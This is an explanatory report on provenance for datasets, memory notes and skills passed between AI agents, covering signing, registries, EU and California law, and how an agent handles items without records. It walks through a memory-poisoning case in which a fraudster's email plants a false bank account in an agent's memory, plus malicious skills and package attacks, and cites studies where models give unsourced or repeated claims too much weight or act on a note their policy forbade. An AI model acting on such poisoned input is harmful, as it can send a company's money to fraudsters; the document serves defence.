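The signature on the summary is valid in both columns because the purchasing agent wrote it. The lineage rule would also have stopped the payment if the model had rated the note's influence at 0.4, so under that rule, whether the manufacturer's payment goes through depends on one model's estimate.

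The origin-bound rule would stop the payment even if the supplier really had changed banks. An employee would then be asked to approve the new account, and could phone the supplier before doing so. Louck doesn't know how often two independent trusted sources exist for routine actions, and a company that rarely has them would get many approval requests. Employees who approve dozens of requests a day may stop reading them.

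### What must travel with the note?

So far, one company has controlled both the memory and the labels, but that changes when the sourcing firm's agent sends its memory to the manufacturer's agent. The firm's monitor may have labelled the account number correctly, but to the manufacturer the label is only a claim by another company's software. Xu and colleagues say that their evaluation doesn't fully cover transfers of authority between agents. Ouyang and Hou treat a message from an agent on a system they don't control as external, the lowest level of trust.

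Treating everything from outside as untrusted is a safe default, but it discards useful information. The manufacturer would treat a price that the firm's agent copied from a signed quote like one from an anonymous email. To tell them apart, it would need several things in addition to the note:

- the original source, with its author's signature if there is one
- the origin label that the firm's software assigned, in a signed field outside the text
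- a list of everything the agent had in front of it when it wrote the note, not just the sources it considered relevant
- a lasting identifier, so that the firm can later report that a source was false and the manufacturer can find every memory based on it.

The recipient should be free to lower a label but should never raise it on the sender's word. If the sourcing firm's software gives the note level *s* and the manufacturer caps anything from that firm at level *r*, the manufacturer should store the note at the lower of the two. User approvals shouldn't transfer at all, because an employee of the sourcing firm may have approved the account number for the firm's own records but has no authority over the manufacturer's money.

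The wording of the stored memory matters too. He and Yu distinguish observed events from attributed reports, and in their scheme a message from someone else can never become an observation. The purchasing agent would store "the sourcing firm reported a new account", with the type of claim recorded outside the text. He and Yu tested rules of this kind, without a language model, on 24 cases they wrote by hand. The rules released none of the 19 unsupported statements, while simple source tags released 18.

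Another option is to let many recipients judge the same memory. In PerMIT's shared version, an entry becomes available without further checks once enough different users or agents have approved its exact content. With the reviewer accuracy that Jiang and colleagues assume, a poisoned entry has a chance below 0.9% of getting through per attempt. In trials with communities of AI agents, none of 12 injected entries got through. Their simulations show that the risk rises when reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. That would be a serious problem with the bank-account note, because every client of the sourcing firm would see the same plausible sentence and few would have a reason to phone the supplier.

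### Two Internet-Drafts

Companies could exchange such details more easily with a common format, and two groups have submitted proposals for one to the Internet Engineering Task Force. Both are individual Internet-Drafts, which are works in progress with no standing as standards.

*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a signed record of an agent's session. The record can contain the user's messages, the model's replies, tool calls and their results, and the model's reasoning where available, with timestamps and links between entries. A company could also register the record in a SCITT-style transparency log. For the bank-account note, such a record would show that the agent opened the fraudster's email shortly before writing the new account number, even if the note listed no parents.

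The draft's first goal is to ensure that the record matches the actual conversation. A signature alone can't do this, because the sourcing firm's software could omit the email and sign the rest. The draft therefore also aims to use remote attestation, in which a system supplies evidence about the software it is running. This would make omissions harder, though the manufacturer would still have to trust the recording software. Complete records would also expose a lot of confidential business information. The sourcing firm negotiates for several clients, and its agent's session might include another client's prices.

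The draft needs more work. According to one passage, JSON records are signed using the JSON standard, which describes a data format and has no signatures, while the abstract names COSE, an actual signing method. The version published in February was due to expire on 29 August 2026. According to slides for an IETF meeting, no IETF standard for such records exists. IETF's *References to draft-birkholz-verifiable-agent-conversations* lists other Internet-Drafts that have started to build on the proposal, including one on auditing delegation between agents.

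The draft *Architecture and Data Model for Persistent Memory in Agentic Systems* (Infantado and Leroux, 2026) describes a data model for agents' memories. Every change to a memory creates a new version and an entry in an append-only history. The provenance fields record the memory's source, the responsible agent, the evidence, the time and any earlier memory it derives from. Each memory also has a validation state (unverified, corroborated, disputed or rejected), though Infantado and Leroux warn that "corroborated" doesn't guarantee truth.

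These fields would give the sourcing firm a standard place to record the email and a way to mark the account number as disputed once someone discovered the fraud. But the reference to a hash or similar integrity check is optional. The states describe a memory's maturity, availability, retention and validation, but not whether the memory may justify a payment, so the manufacturer would have to add its own authority label on arrival. The draft expires on 20 January 2027 unless someone renews or replaces it, so two companies that want to exchange memories now would do better to write the fields they need into their contract.

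## Who runs the registries and trust lists, and what does the law require?

A contract can define what two companies owe each other, but a purchasing agent also receives items from publishers its owner has never dealt with. The agent depends on some institution to admit those publishers as signers, withdraw trust from bad ones and settle disputes.

### Who decides who gets in?

C2PA's trust list contains certificate issuers, not publishers. C2PA (2025) will list any organisation that runs a certificate authority and meets its certificate policy. Listed issuers can give signing certificates only to products that C2PA has approved. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*, a developer seeking approval signs a legal agreement, supplies evidence such as diagrams and documentation, and answers questions from the programme's staff. The sourcing firm could avoid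 this process by signing its price dataset with an approved product, but software it wrote itself would need approval.

*The C2PA Conformance Program* (Trust Over IP, 2025) says the programme initially relied on applicants' own assurances because audits were complex and C2PA wanted to launch quickly. Certificate issuers set their own fees. SSL.com's certificates are free, according to *Free C2PA Claim Signing Certificates*, but the product must pass the programme first.

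A verifier can also use someone else's list. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, keeps one for news publishers. To join, a publisher needs a credential from IPTC and a certificate in the publisher's name, normally from one of five named issuers. IPTC's list therefore ties a key to a publisher, while C2PA's ties it to a product. A trade association could keep a similar list of parts suppliers. The manufacturer could then check which supplier had signed a file, which would be more useful than knowing that an approved program had signed it.

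Sigstore excludes few people, because it issues a certificate to any person or workflow with an account at a provider it accepts, without checking whether the holder is honest. The choice of providers can still shut people out. When PyPI, the main registry for Python software, introduced attestations in 2024, a developer complained in the discussion *PyPI now supports digital attestations* that even the manual method required GitHub. PyPI has since added support for companies that run their own GitLab servers and for organisations with their own identity providers (PyPI, 2025).

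Registries have the most direct power over publishers, because they can remove a package or close an account. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, runs npm, and the non-profit Python Software Foundation runs PyPI. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook (2026) reports that publishers created 130,000 projects on PyPI in 2025, but only one full-time employee handles safety, with a handful of volunteers and outside helpers.

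The Agentic AI Foundation has maintained the Agent Skills specification, which defines a file format, since October. The operator of each skill registry still decides who may publish there.

| Who runs it | Whom can they exclude? | Who pays? | What can they do about a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2PA | Issuers and products that don't meet its rules | Product makers, through issuers' fees | Remove the issuer or product from its lists |
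| Certificate issuers | Applicants that fail their checks | Mostly their customers | Revoke the certificate |
| Sigstore | Users of account providers it doesn't accept | Companies that support the project | Stop accepting a provider; the log shows what was signed |
| npm | Publishers | GitHub | Remove the package |
| PyPI | Publishers | Sponsors and donors | Remove the package |
| Agentic AI Foundation | Nobody directly | Member companies | Change the specification |

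None of the remedies in the last column returns the manufacturer's money. Some issuers offer warranties, but a free service rarely promises compensation, so the manufacturer would usually have to seek it from the sender. Removal can also come late. According to the analyst firm RedMonk (2026), a malicious package stayed on Rust's registry for ten days before it was removed in December 2025. The removal would not have helped an agent that installed the package on the first day unless somebody told the agent's operator.

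### Which standards are finished?

Several standards bodies are working on parts of the problem. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) finds less direct duplication between W3C and the IETF than one might expect. Two IETF groups, for example, have narrow tasks. AIPREF is working on a way for publishers to state whether AI systems may use their content, but it doesn't enforce those preferences or identify the visiting software. Web Bot Auth gives automated visitors to websites a cryptographic way to prove who they are.

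NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative is at an earlier stage. The law firm Pillsbury describes sessions in which NIST's AI centre asked finance, health care and education organisations what makes agents hard to deploy, to inform future standards and possible guidance. NIST has also published its identity principles, but neither the sessions nor the principles produced a format for items agents exchange.

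| Task | Work | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe lineage | W3C's PROV | Finished in 2013 | Anything, in general terms |
| Sign claims about a person, company or thing | W3C's Verifiable Credentials 2.0 | Finished in 2025 | Anything, but with no fields for these items |
| Describe purchased or shared data | OASIS's Data Provenance Standards | First draft in May 2026 | Datasets |
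| Describe stored memories | Internet-Draft by Infantado and Leroux | Individual draft | Memories |
| Record an agent's session | Internet-Draft by Birkholz and colleagues | Individual draft | Sessions in which agents write memories |
| Package a skill | Agent Skills | In use, with no signing rule | Skills |
| Identify software visiting a website | IETF's Web Bot Auth | In development | The visitor, not what it carries |
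| Identify and authorise agents | NIST's identity project | Principles published; project under way | Agents, with some tracking of data flows |

None of these defines fields for datasets, memories and skills together. An in-toto attestation or an entry in a SCITT log could cover all three, since both accept a statement about any file. But the recipient would still need to know what the statement means. If the sender marks a file "reviewed", a person might have read it, software might have scanned it, or no one might have checked it.

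Microsoft's *Data Provenance Model for AI Agents* comes closer to what two agents need, although it describes one company's toolkit and is not a standard. Its sample record gives the data's source (a tool, a file, a user or another agent), the sending agent's identifier, a hash, any transformation and the purpose. If one agent summarises a customer's record for another, the summary gets its own provenance record with a link to the earlier one. However, Microsoft lists tracking of those links as "Planned". The sample record also has no signature field, so the manufacturer would need to add one before relying on a record from the sourcing firm.

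### What does the EU's AI Act require?

Three articles of the AI Act deal with the origin of data or content. Article 10 sets data governance rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education or credit. Among other things, providers (the companies that develop these systems or market them under their own name) must document how they collected the training, validation and testing data and where it came from.

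That duty does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed it. According to the law firm Cooley, the duty will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products, and some systems that public authorities use have longer to comply. Microsoft's provenance document still gives August 2026. It also presents Article 10 as a requirement to track data that flows through a running agent, but the article is about data for developing and testing a system. It therefore does not cover a price list that the purchasing agent reads while working, and ordinary purchasing software is unlikely to be high-risk anyway.

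Since August 2025, Article 53 has required providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models that most agents run on, to publish a summary of the content they used for training. They must also document their models for companies that build on them, including the type and provenance of the training data, with some relief for open-source models. The purchasing agent's developer could use this documentation to learn about the model it was buying, but not about the sourcing firm's dataset.

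Article 50 requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read, and to make the marks detectable. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Fines for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a business federation in Luxembourg.

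### Does any of this reach two agents talking to each other?

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exclude from the marking duty output that passes only between machines, such as agent-to-agent communication, as long as no person perceives it. They also exclude source code, including markup and configuration files. The guidelines are not binding. In a covering note, the European Commission (2026) approved their content in July but said they would apply only after formal adoption in every official language.

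On this reading, the sourcing firm's agent could send all three deliveries without a mark. The price dataset and the bank-account note would not need one because they pass from machine to machine. The skill is harder to classify because it mixes scripts with prose, but it is arguably markup that software interprets. If a person had written the skill, it would not need a mark either.

If the purchasing agent shows the note to an employee for approval, the exclusion for agent-to-agent messages may no longer apply, and the note may need a mark showing that an AI system wrote it. The employee probably knows that already, and the mark would not show that the account number came from an unverified email. The Commission expressly says that providers need not keep a full provenance chain.

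A separate part of Article 50 requires AI systems to identify themselves to the people they deal with. The Commission interprets this to mean an agent must disclose that it is artificial and whom it acts for. If the sourcing firm's agent emails the manufacturer's buyer, it must identify the firm, but a background call to the purchasing agent is exempt. The guidelines recommend verifiable credentials where feasible, and suggest that European digital identity wallets and the proposed business wallets could hold them.

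The guidelines recommend that an agent disclose to its own user that it is an AI system at key steps, including when it relies on output from other AI systems. This is the closest they come to covering the exchange between agents. The purchasing agent might therefore have to remind the buyer that an AI system was preparing the payment, but it would not have to check the sourcing firm's signature. Ordinary fraud and contract law still applies to the exchange, but it mostly helps after the payment has been made.

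### What do California's laws add?

California has one law on training data and another on AI-generated media. The first, AB 2013, has required developers since January 2026 to publish a high-level summary of the data behind AI systems they offer to the public. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists 12 topics for the summary, including the datasets' sources or owners, when the data was collected and whether the developer used synthetic data. Developers must also publish a summary for a fine-tuned version that works materially differently from the original.

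If the sourcing firm fine-tuned a model on its suppliers' prices and released it to the public in California, it would therefore have to publish a summary. It would not have to do so if it only sold the price dataset. The law does not require a list of individual works, so a recipient could not use the summary to check whether a particular poisoned file had been used to train a model.

Elon Musk's xAI is challenging the law as compelled speech and says that even a partial list of sources would help its rivals. California replies that the summaries are factual product information and that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to reveal. A district judge refused to block the law in March. The appeal court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November, so the law remains in force. Lawfare points out that the outcome could affect other disclosure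 rules, because it may settle how strictly courts examine them.

California's other law, the AI Transparency Act, took effect in August 2026, and SB 1000, enacted on 30 September, rewrote much of it. The amended act applies to anyone who makes a generative AI system publicly accessible in California, whereas the original covered only systems with more than a million monthly users. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that providers must embed a hidden disclosure that gives the provider, the system and its version, the time and a unique identifier. They must also offer a free tool for checking the disclosure.

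These details would be useful in a provenance record, but the requirement covers only images, video and audio, not tables of prices, memory notes or skills. Large online platforms and sites that host generative AI systems get their own duties on 1 January 2027, according to TechInformed. These duties may apply to model hubs, but they won't require a hub to verify who made a dataset.

### How many publishers use provenance?

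The best recent figures come from package registries. Many now offer trusted publishing, which lets an automated workflow prove its identity with a short-lived token instead of a stored password. PyPI counted more than 50,000 projects using it at the end of 2025, and these accounted for over 20% of the files uploaded that year. Projects that use it with PyPI's standard GitHub workflow also produce an attestation by default, as Sigstore explains, but trusted publishing alone is not a provenance record, so the share of files with attestations is probably somewhat lower than 20%.

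Commit's *Half of npm's Top Packages Don't Use Trusted Publishing* checked the 27 most-downloaded npm packages and found that about half did not use trusted publishing. Commit sells scores based on such checks, and little can be inferred about the rest of the registry from 27 packages, but compromising these packages would do enormous damage.

Figures for model and dataset hubs, such as those in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, measure documentation rather than signatures, and that documentation is often missing. A comparable rate for skill marketplaces would be hard to define until skills have a common signing method.

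Low adoption weakens provenance even for the publishers that use it. Suppose one item in 300 is malicious, and no malicious item has provenance. The chance that an item without provenance is malicious rises from 0.33% to only 0.42% if 20% of honest items have provenance, but to about 6% if 95% do. This assumption is favorable to provenance, since the malicious TanStack packages had valid attestations. Even so, a missing record isn't much of a warning while most honest publishers don't supply one.

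### Should registries make it compulsory?

The strongest argument for a mandate is that while provenance is optional, an attacker with a stolen password can leave it out, and the upload looks like thousands of legitimate ones. If a registry refused uploads without provenance, the attacker would have to compromise the build process as well. The TanStack attacker did that, so a mandate would block some attacks but not all.

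How the registry introduces the rule matters a lot. PyPI got many attestations without a rule, because publishers who already used the standard workflow didn't have to change anything. Registries can also do some of the work themselves. Since September, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026), a maintainer can approve a held package only after npm has finished scanning it for malware. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) recommends that maintainers limit a workflow to submitting versions for this approval.

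Small publishers would struggle more with rules that require extra people. The blog Adventures in Nodeland proposes that a second maintainer approve every release of high-impact packages, such as the top 0.1% by downloads. This would stop an attacker who had taken over one account. But Commit's *State of npm Supply Chain Trust* (2026) found that seven of the ten most-downloaded npm packages have a single maintainer. Their maintainers might recruit strangers just to comply, which could make the packages less secure. A registry that imposed such a rule should help find and pay the second reviewer.

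A mandate also gives more power to whoever defines acceptable provenance. GitHub already stores much of the world's open-source code, runs many of the builds, issues identity tokens for them and owns npm. If npm accepted provenance only from GitHub's machines, a developer who lost a GitHub account would also be unable to publish to npm. California's new law also gives more power to established standards bodies, because it defines provenance data through their widely adopted specifications. It does not name C2PA, but few other organisations have a specification that fits.

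A modest mandate would avoid most of these problems. The registry could sign a record of each upload's account, file hash and time. This would require nothing from publishers and would let a recipient detect whether the file was later swapped. The registry could also make build provenance the default, require it first from the most-downloaded packages and accept it from several build platforms. It would need to let refused publishers appeal to someone other than the person who refused them. The case for requiring build provenance is weaker for skills, since a build record reveals little about a folder of text.

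The California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) includes a statement by the chairs of the European working group on marking that the EU's rules were aligned with California's, which should let a company use much the same marks for its images and video in both places. But a European registry still might not recognise an American company's identity credential, or the reverse. If it accepted only credentials from European business wallets, an American sourcing firm might be unable to publish there. The registry could instead accept several issuers and show recipients which one had checked the publisher, so that the manufacturer could decide which issuers to trust.

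## What should an agent do when provenance is missing?

Whatever registries and lawmakers decide, the purchasing agent will keep receiving items with no record of where they came from. It could refuse them all, treat them like any other item, use them only for some purposes, or hold them until someone learns more about them. Each option has good arguments for it.

### The case for each rule

ActiveState's *beyond dependency cooldowns* argues that a business should verify a package's provenance before admitting it to its approved catalogue, and refuse the package if provenance is missing. ActiveState sells software of this kind. A scanner has to recognise an attack and a waiting period has to outlast it, but an admission rule works the same way however old the release is. Ordinary software can enforce the rule, so an attacker can't persuade an agent to waive it. The rule also gives publishers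 a reason to start signing their packages.

C2PA takes nearly the opposite view. In its explainer, it answers "Maybe" when asked whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials, and says it does not want to create a "two-tier media ecosystem". Adding a provenance record is optional, ordinary editing tools can leave gaps in it, and anyone can remove it. A recipient that takes missing provenance as a sign of deception will therefore misjudge many honest people.

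A recipient can also accept an item but limit its authority, meaning what it is allowed to cause. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) proposes that an agent writing research answers may assert what it has direct or verified evidence for, should attribute a first-hand report to whoever made it, and should hedge anything relayed or unverified. Under this rule, the purchasing agent could tell an employee that someone has reported a new bank account, but not that the supplier has changed banks. Louck's rule for memories applies the same idea to actions.

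An agent might hold an item because time and scrutiny can supply some of the evidence that the missing record would have given. Willison (2026) called dependency cooldowns, which are waits of a few days before installing a new software release, "our best defense right now". During the wait, the agent can scan the item or look for an independent source that confirms it.

The right choice depends on how likely an item without a record is to be harmful, and on how much harm it could do.

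### How much of a warning is a missing record?

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in light of evidence, gives the likelihood. Let *m* be the share of items that are malicious, *h* the share of honest items with valid provenance, and *a* the share of malicious items with valid provenance. The probability that an item without a record is malicious is then

*m*(1 − *a*) / [*m*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *m*)(1 − *h*)].

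The table assumes that 1% of all items are malicious.

| Honest items with provenance | Malicious items with provenance | Risk if the record is missing | Risk if the record is valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 1.1% | 0% |
| 95% | None | 16.8% | 0% |
| 95% | 50% | 9.2% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 50% | 0.5% | 9.2% |

As in the earlier example of mandatory provenance, a missing record is a real warning only when most honest publishers sign. Even when 95% of honest items have a record, about five in six items without one are harmless. The warning also weakens if attackers can get valid records, as the TanStack attacker did. The last row shows a hypothetical case in which attackers adopt signing faster than honest publishers, which would make an item with a valid record more likely to be malicious than one without.

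C2PA's "Maybe" is a fair description of the present, because most honest publishers still don't supply a record.

A small risk can be acceptable for one purpose and too large for another, depending on the consequences of an error. If the purchasing agent paid €50,000 into a new account on the strength of a note with a 1.1% chance of being fraudulent, it would lose €550 on average, while calling the supplier to check would cost a few euros. If the agent used a price list with the same risk to decide whom to ask for a quote, the likely loss would be a wasted email.

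### Five ways to have no usable record

Software often reports every problem with a record as "not verified", which hides differences that a recipient could act on.

| State | Common innocent cause | What the recipient should do |
|---|---|---|
| Never recorded | The publisher doesn't sign anything | Limit what the item can cause |
| Stripped | A website, email gateway or text filter removed the record | Ask for the original, or search for the file's hash in a public log |
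| Expired | The certificate ran out and nobody had added a trusted timestamp | Compare the file with a hash saved while the certificate was valid |
| Unverifiable | The issuer is not on the trust list, or the revocation service is offline | Try again, or ask whoever maintains the trust list |
| Failed verification | A spreadsheet program saved the file again | Reject this copy and fetch another |

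If the suspicions about 256-bit elliptic curves prove correct, many signatures that now pass will become unverifiable. Recipients would lose a reason to trust the signed items, though the items would be no more dangerous than before.

A recipient can't safely give an unsigned item any authority that it would refuse to a tampered one, unless it has another way to tell whether the item should be signed. An attacker who alters a signed file can also delete the signature, and the file then looks as if nobody ever signed it. A failed check is still worse than no record, because it means the file has changed since the publisher signed it.

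How much a missing signature matters depends on the publisher's signing history. Suppose a publisher has signed 99% of its honest releases, 1% of the releases under its name are malicious, and attackers can't sign. By Bayes' rule, an unsigned release then has about a 50% chance of being malicious. If the publisher has never signed anything, a missing signature is no evidence and the risk stays at 1%. The purchasing agent's software should therefore remember who normally signs. If a regular signer's release arrives unsigned, the software should hold it and contact the publisher by a route it already knows. Even if the cause is only a broken release workflow, the publisher would want to know.

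### Do language models discount doubtful sources on their own?

Agents seem to need a rule for handling claims of unknown origin. The evidence suggests that without one, most models give such claims too much weight and respond to the wrong features of a source.

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told each model that a named news site gave a particular answer. They varied the site's reliability and the claim's accuracy separately, over nearly 670,000 trials. A model that weighed sources well would change its answer more for a reliable site. The correlation between reliability and the size of the change was close to zero, and did not exceed 0.06 for any model. The sites' popularity had about twice as much influence as their reliability, though both effects were small. Larger and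 newer models were better at recognising when a claim would bring their answers closer to the truth, but no better at weighing sources.

Asking the models to rate each site before answering helped only a little. Their ratings correlated moderately (0.41) with published reliability scores, but the models often failed to apply those ratings when they revised their answers.

The newest of these 13 models was GPT-5, which is now well behind the best. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) tested several more recent models by asking how likely a statement was before and after they received a relevant piece of information. When the prompt presented the information as something the model had learned, OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol moved its estimate by an average of 25.3 points in the expected direction. When the prompt began the same information with "Someone said that", the movement was 5.4 points smaller. Jhang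 had no human answers to show how much smaller it should be. But the information kept almost four-fifths of its influence when it came from an unnamed "someone", which seems too much for a decision about a payment.

Merely mentioning a good source can also be persuasive. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models are particularly influenced by a lookup tool's output, and most are influenced nearly as much when a user just says the tool gave that answer. A fraudster who writes "your supplier database already shows the new account" might therefore have much of the database's influence without needing access to it.

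Repetition can also mislead models. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models conflicting facts about fictional people and organisations. All the models preferred a fact with a named source to one without, which is a sensible default. But when the researchers showed a social media user's version twice, all the models came to favour it over a government agency's, although the second copy added no evidence. Telling models to ignore repetition reduced the effect but usually didn't remove it.

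Models can also detect a problem and still rely on the source. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, put fabricated statistics into workplace discussions in which four sources disagreed. In one case, an analyst reported a range of uncertainty far too narrow for the amount of data. All six models could identify that flaw when given the claim alone, four of them every time. In the discussions, however, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. One model called the range "suspicious" in its reasoning, then decided to give the analyst's figure significant weight. A prompt that named the exact checks to perform didn't help the models distinguish valid statistics from impossible ones. Where it reduced their reliance on the false figures, they also relied less on the valid ones.

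### Claims from other agents

An agent that hears the same thing from several other agents faces a similar problem. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found that models were more likely to abandon a right answer when their peers agreed on a wrong one than to correct a wrong answer when their peers agreed on the right one. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) found that honest agents can keep passing on false evidence after the agent that introduced it has left the discussion.

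Credentials can make models more likely to accept a wrong answer. According to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models went along with a wrong majority 13.3% of the time when the prompt said nothing about the other agents' identities, and 23.5% of the time when those agents had a safety credential. Conformity fell by about 10 points when the majority lacked the credential. The models discounted agents without credentials, but they also treated a credential as evidence that an answer was correct.

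The most encouraging evidence comes from Jiao and colleagues, who wrote 100 sets of web pages in which several pages repeated a claim from a single weak source, such as an anonymous forum post whose author admitted to guessing. Seven of twelve models presented the claim as established in 29% to 96% of cases, but the other five, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, did so in at most 5%. Those five still accepted most claims that had independent primary sources.

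Another test made every page sound equally neutral, so only the citations showed whether the pages shared a source. GPT-5.5 accepted 4 of 100 claims with a shared origin and 93 of 100 with two independent origins. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 68 and 75, respectively. Haiku had done well in the main test because the weak source sounded weak, and a competent fraudster would avoid wording that gives this away.

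Further training may help. Schuster and colleagues reduced the effect of repetition in one small model by up to 79%, and *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to help agents tell reliable peers from unreliable ones. A company choosing an agent today usually can't know how well such training will hold up against deliberate deception.

### Why the rule belongs outside the model

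Written instructions may only partly make up for a model's poor judgement. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, tested this on five open-weight models. The models had to choose actions using reliable evidence, sometimes alongside a conflicting claim labelled as untrusted. A written policy on which sources could decide the action reduced the error rate from 14.9% to 9.5%. Without the conflicting claim, the error rate was 6.7%, so the claim still influenced the models despite the policy. The policy's benefit ranged from 18 percentage points for one model to none for another.

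One of their cases shows how such an error can stay hidden. A customer had asked to check two bags, but an old note listed four. The model correctly answered two. When the researchers removed the customer's current request, it answered four, although the policy did not allow it to rely on the old note. A purchasing agent could likewise ignore a false account number for months, then use it when the supplier database fails to respond.

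For payments, code and other consequential actions, software outside the model should therefore enforce the rule. It should look up which actions an item is allowed to trigger and block all others, whatever the model concludes. Liao and colleagues also show why each part of an action should need its own permission. An unsigned note might justify opening a payment form but not filling in the account number.

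When an agent is answering a question, software can judge the sources once and pass the verdict to the model. In Jiao and colleagues' tests, four models that often overstated weak claims presented none of 400 as established when given a correct verdict on the sources and a short briefing. They also accepted all 384 well-supported claims. But when the verdict wrongly described weak claims as well supported, the models accepted 159 of 164, so whatever produces the verdict needs careful testing.

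### Does pinning work without a publisher's signature?

A recipient can create part of the missing record itself by pinning the item, which means saving the hash of a version that someone has approved and refusing any other version. Pinning shows whether the item has changed since approval, but not who wrote it.

In *We pinned every AI skill we run to a hash*, Alfred and Bob (2026) describe a small trial at Workloft, where they pinned 60 skills, plugins and software packages on the main computer that runs the company's agents. A daily check, which takes about six seconds, reports any file that has been added, removed or changed. The check responded correctly in all ten test cases they had prepared themselves, including a new line in a skill's instructions and an edit with a faked date. An older scan of configuration files had missed the planted changes because it didn't look in the folders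 that contained them.

Ten home-made cases are weak evidence of how often real attacks occur, but the result isn't surprising because comparing hashes is simple. Deciding whether to approve a change is harder. Workloft normally waits 14 days and then has a person read the differences. It also labels suspicious features, such as text that mentions access tokens, although 9 of its 60 approved items would be labelled if they were new. The labels appear only when something has changed, so they don't create extra alerts.

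A pin on a skill, like a signature, doesn't cover what the skill downloads later. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a January 2026 demonstration in which a harmless script installed a library without specifying its version. An attacker could publish a malicious version of that library after the review, too late for reviewers to find it, and the script would install it the next time it ran.

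### Does waiting work?

Most of the evidence for waiting periods comes from reviews of past attacks. *package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites William Woodruff's review of ten software supply-chain attacks, eight of which had a window of opportunity of less than a week. *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense*, a personal review of 21 incidents, estimates that malicious code was available for about four hours in the attack on Axios, a popular JavaScript library, and about a day in the attack on Nx. Datadog, a monitoring company, calculates that waiting even one day would have avoided the Axios attack.

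GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* also cites a review of 21 incidents, apparently the same one, to support Dependabot's three-day default. These lists include only attacks that were discovered and publicised, so they probably make waiting look more effective than it is. A week's wait would not have protected against the malicious Rust package that stayed in its registry for ten days.

Few projects chose to wait before GitHub made it the default. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, examined 1,462 popular repositories and found that 135 had turned on a waiting period by the end of April 2026. Most of those with a general delay chose seven days. Another repository had misspelled the setting's name, so its delay did nothing, which is a good reason to test that a rule actually blocks something. The study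 did not measure whether waiting prevented attacks.

Waiting to install a new version may delay a security fix. *YUL* (2026) points out that cooldowns lengthen the time a project runs outdated software with known weaknesses. *TanStack and the provenance gap*, which recommends a four-day wait, therefore calls for a way to install urgent fixes early. The recipient should check that a fix matches a public security notice, since an attacker can describe any release as urgent.

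Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* repeats the objection that waiting only helps if someone else examines the release. The objection is fair, although Sonatype sells an alternative to waiting. Someone will probably examine a new release of a popular package even if every user waits, because security companies scan new releases automatically. One scanner flagged the malicious TanStack packages within six minutes. But an agent that receives a private skill or a note about a bank account has to investigate for itself during the wait.

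### A decision table

The four rules are compatible once the recipient considers what an item could cause. The table covers items that never had a record, or whose record the recipient can't recover. If an item failed verification, or came unsigned from a publisher that normally signs, the recipient should hold it until someone has explained the failure or the missing signature.

| What the item would do | Dataset | Memory | Skill |
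|---|---|---|---|
| Inform an answer | Use it, and say that the source is unconfirmed | Report it as a claim, naming the sender if known | Describe it, but don't follow its instructions |
| Train a model | Leave it out unless someone can trace or replace the data | Leave it out | Leave it out |
| Run code | Read it as plain data, with any scripts or macros disabled | Never take a command from it | Hold it, inspect it, pin it, and test it without passwords or network access |
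| Move money | Confirm the price with the supplier before ordering | Confirm the details through a contact already on file | Give it no access to payments until a person has approved this exact version |

The rule is stricter for training than for answering because training is harder to undo. An employee can ignore a doubtful answer, but removing the influence of a few hundred poisoned documents may require retraining the model. Inspecting the data or testing the trained model may also miss a backdoor.

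Code gets a stricter rule than text because it can act before anyone reads the result. The restrictions should apply to the program that runs the skill, since a warning in the agent's instructions would leave the decision to the model.

### The purchasing agent with every record removed

Suppose the price dataset, the bank-account note and the invoice skill all arrive without a signature, manifest or card, or any sign of which agent sent them. The software first hashes each file and records when it arrived, then searches public logs and registries for the hashes. A match for the skill would recover some of its missing history, but the private price dataset and the note probably wouldn't appear in them.

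The purchasing agent can use the price dataset to decide which suppliers to contact. If the dataset shows a cheaper bolt, the agent asks that supplier for a written quote and orders only at the quoted price. A false low price then leads to an unnecessary enquiry. A false high price could do more damage, because the agent might never contact a cheaper supplier. The agent should therefore also ask for quotes from its usual suppliers and a few that rank poorly in the dataset. The manufacturer shouldn't use the data to train a price-forecasting model.

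The agent stores the note about the supplier's new account as a report from an unidentified sender and leaves the existing account unchanged. When the next invoice arrives, the payment software flags the unresolved report and prompts an employee to call the supplier on the number already on file. If the supplier confirms the change, the employee records the new account with the supplier as its source, and the note's origin no longer matters. If nobody answers, the payment should wait, because paying a few days late is better than risking sending the money to a stranger.

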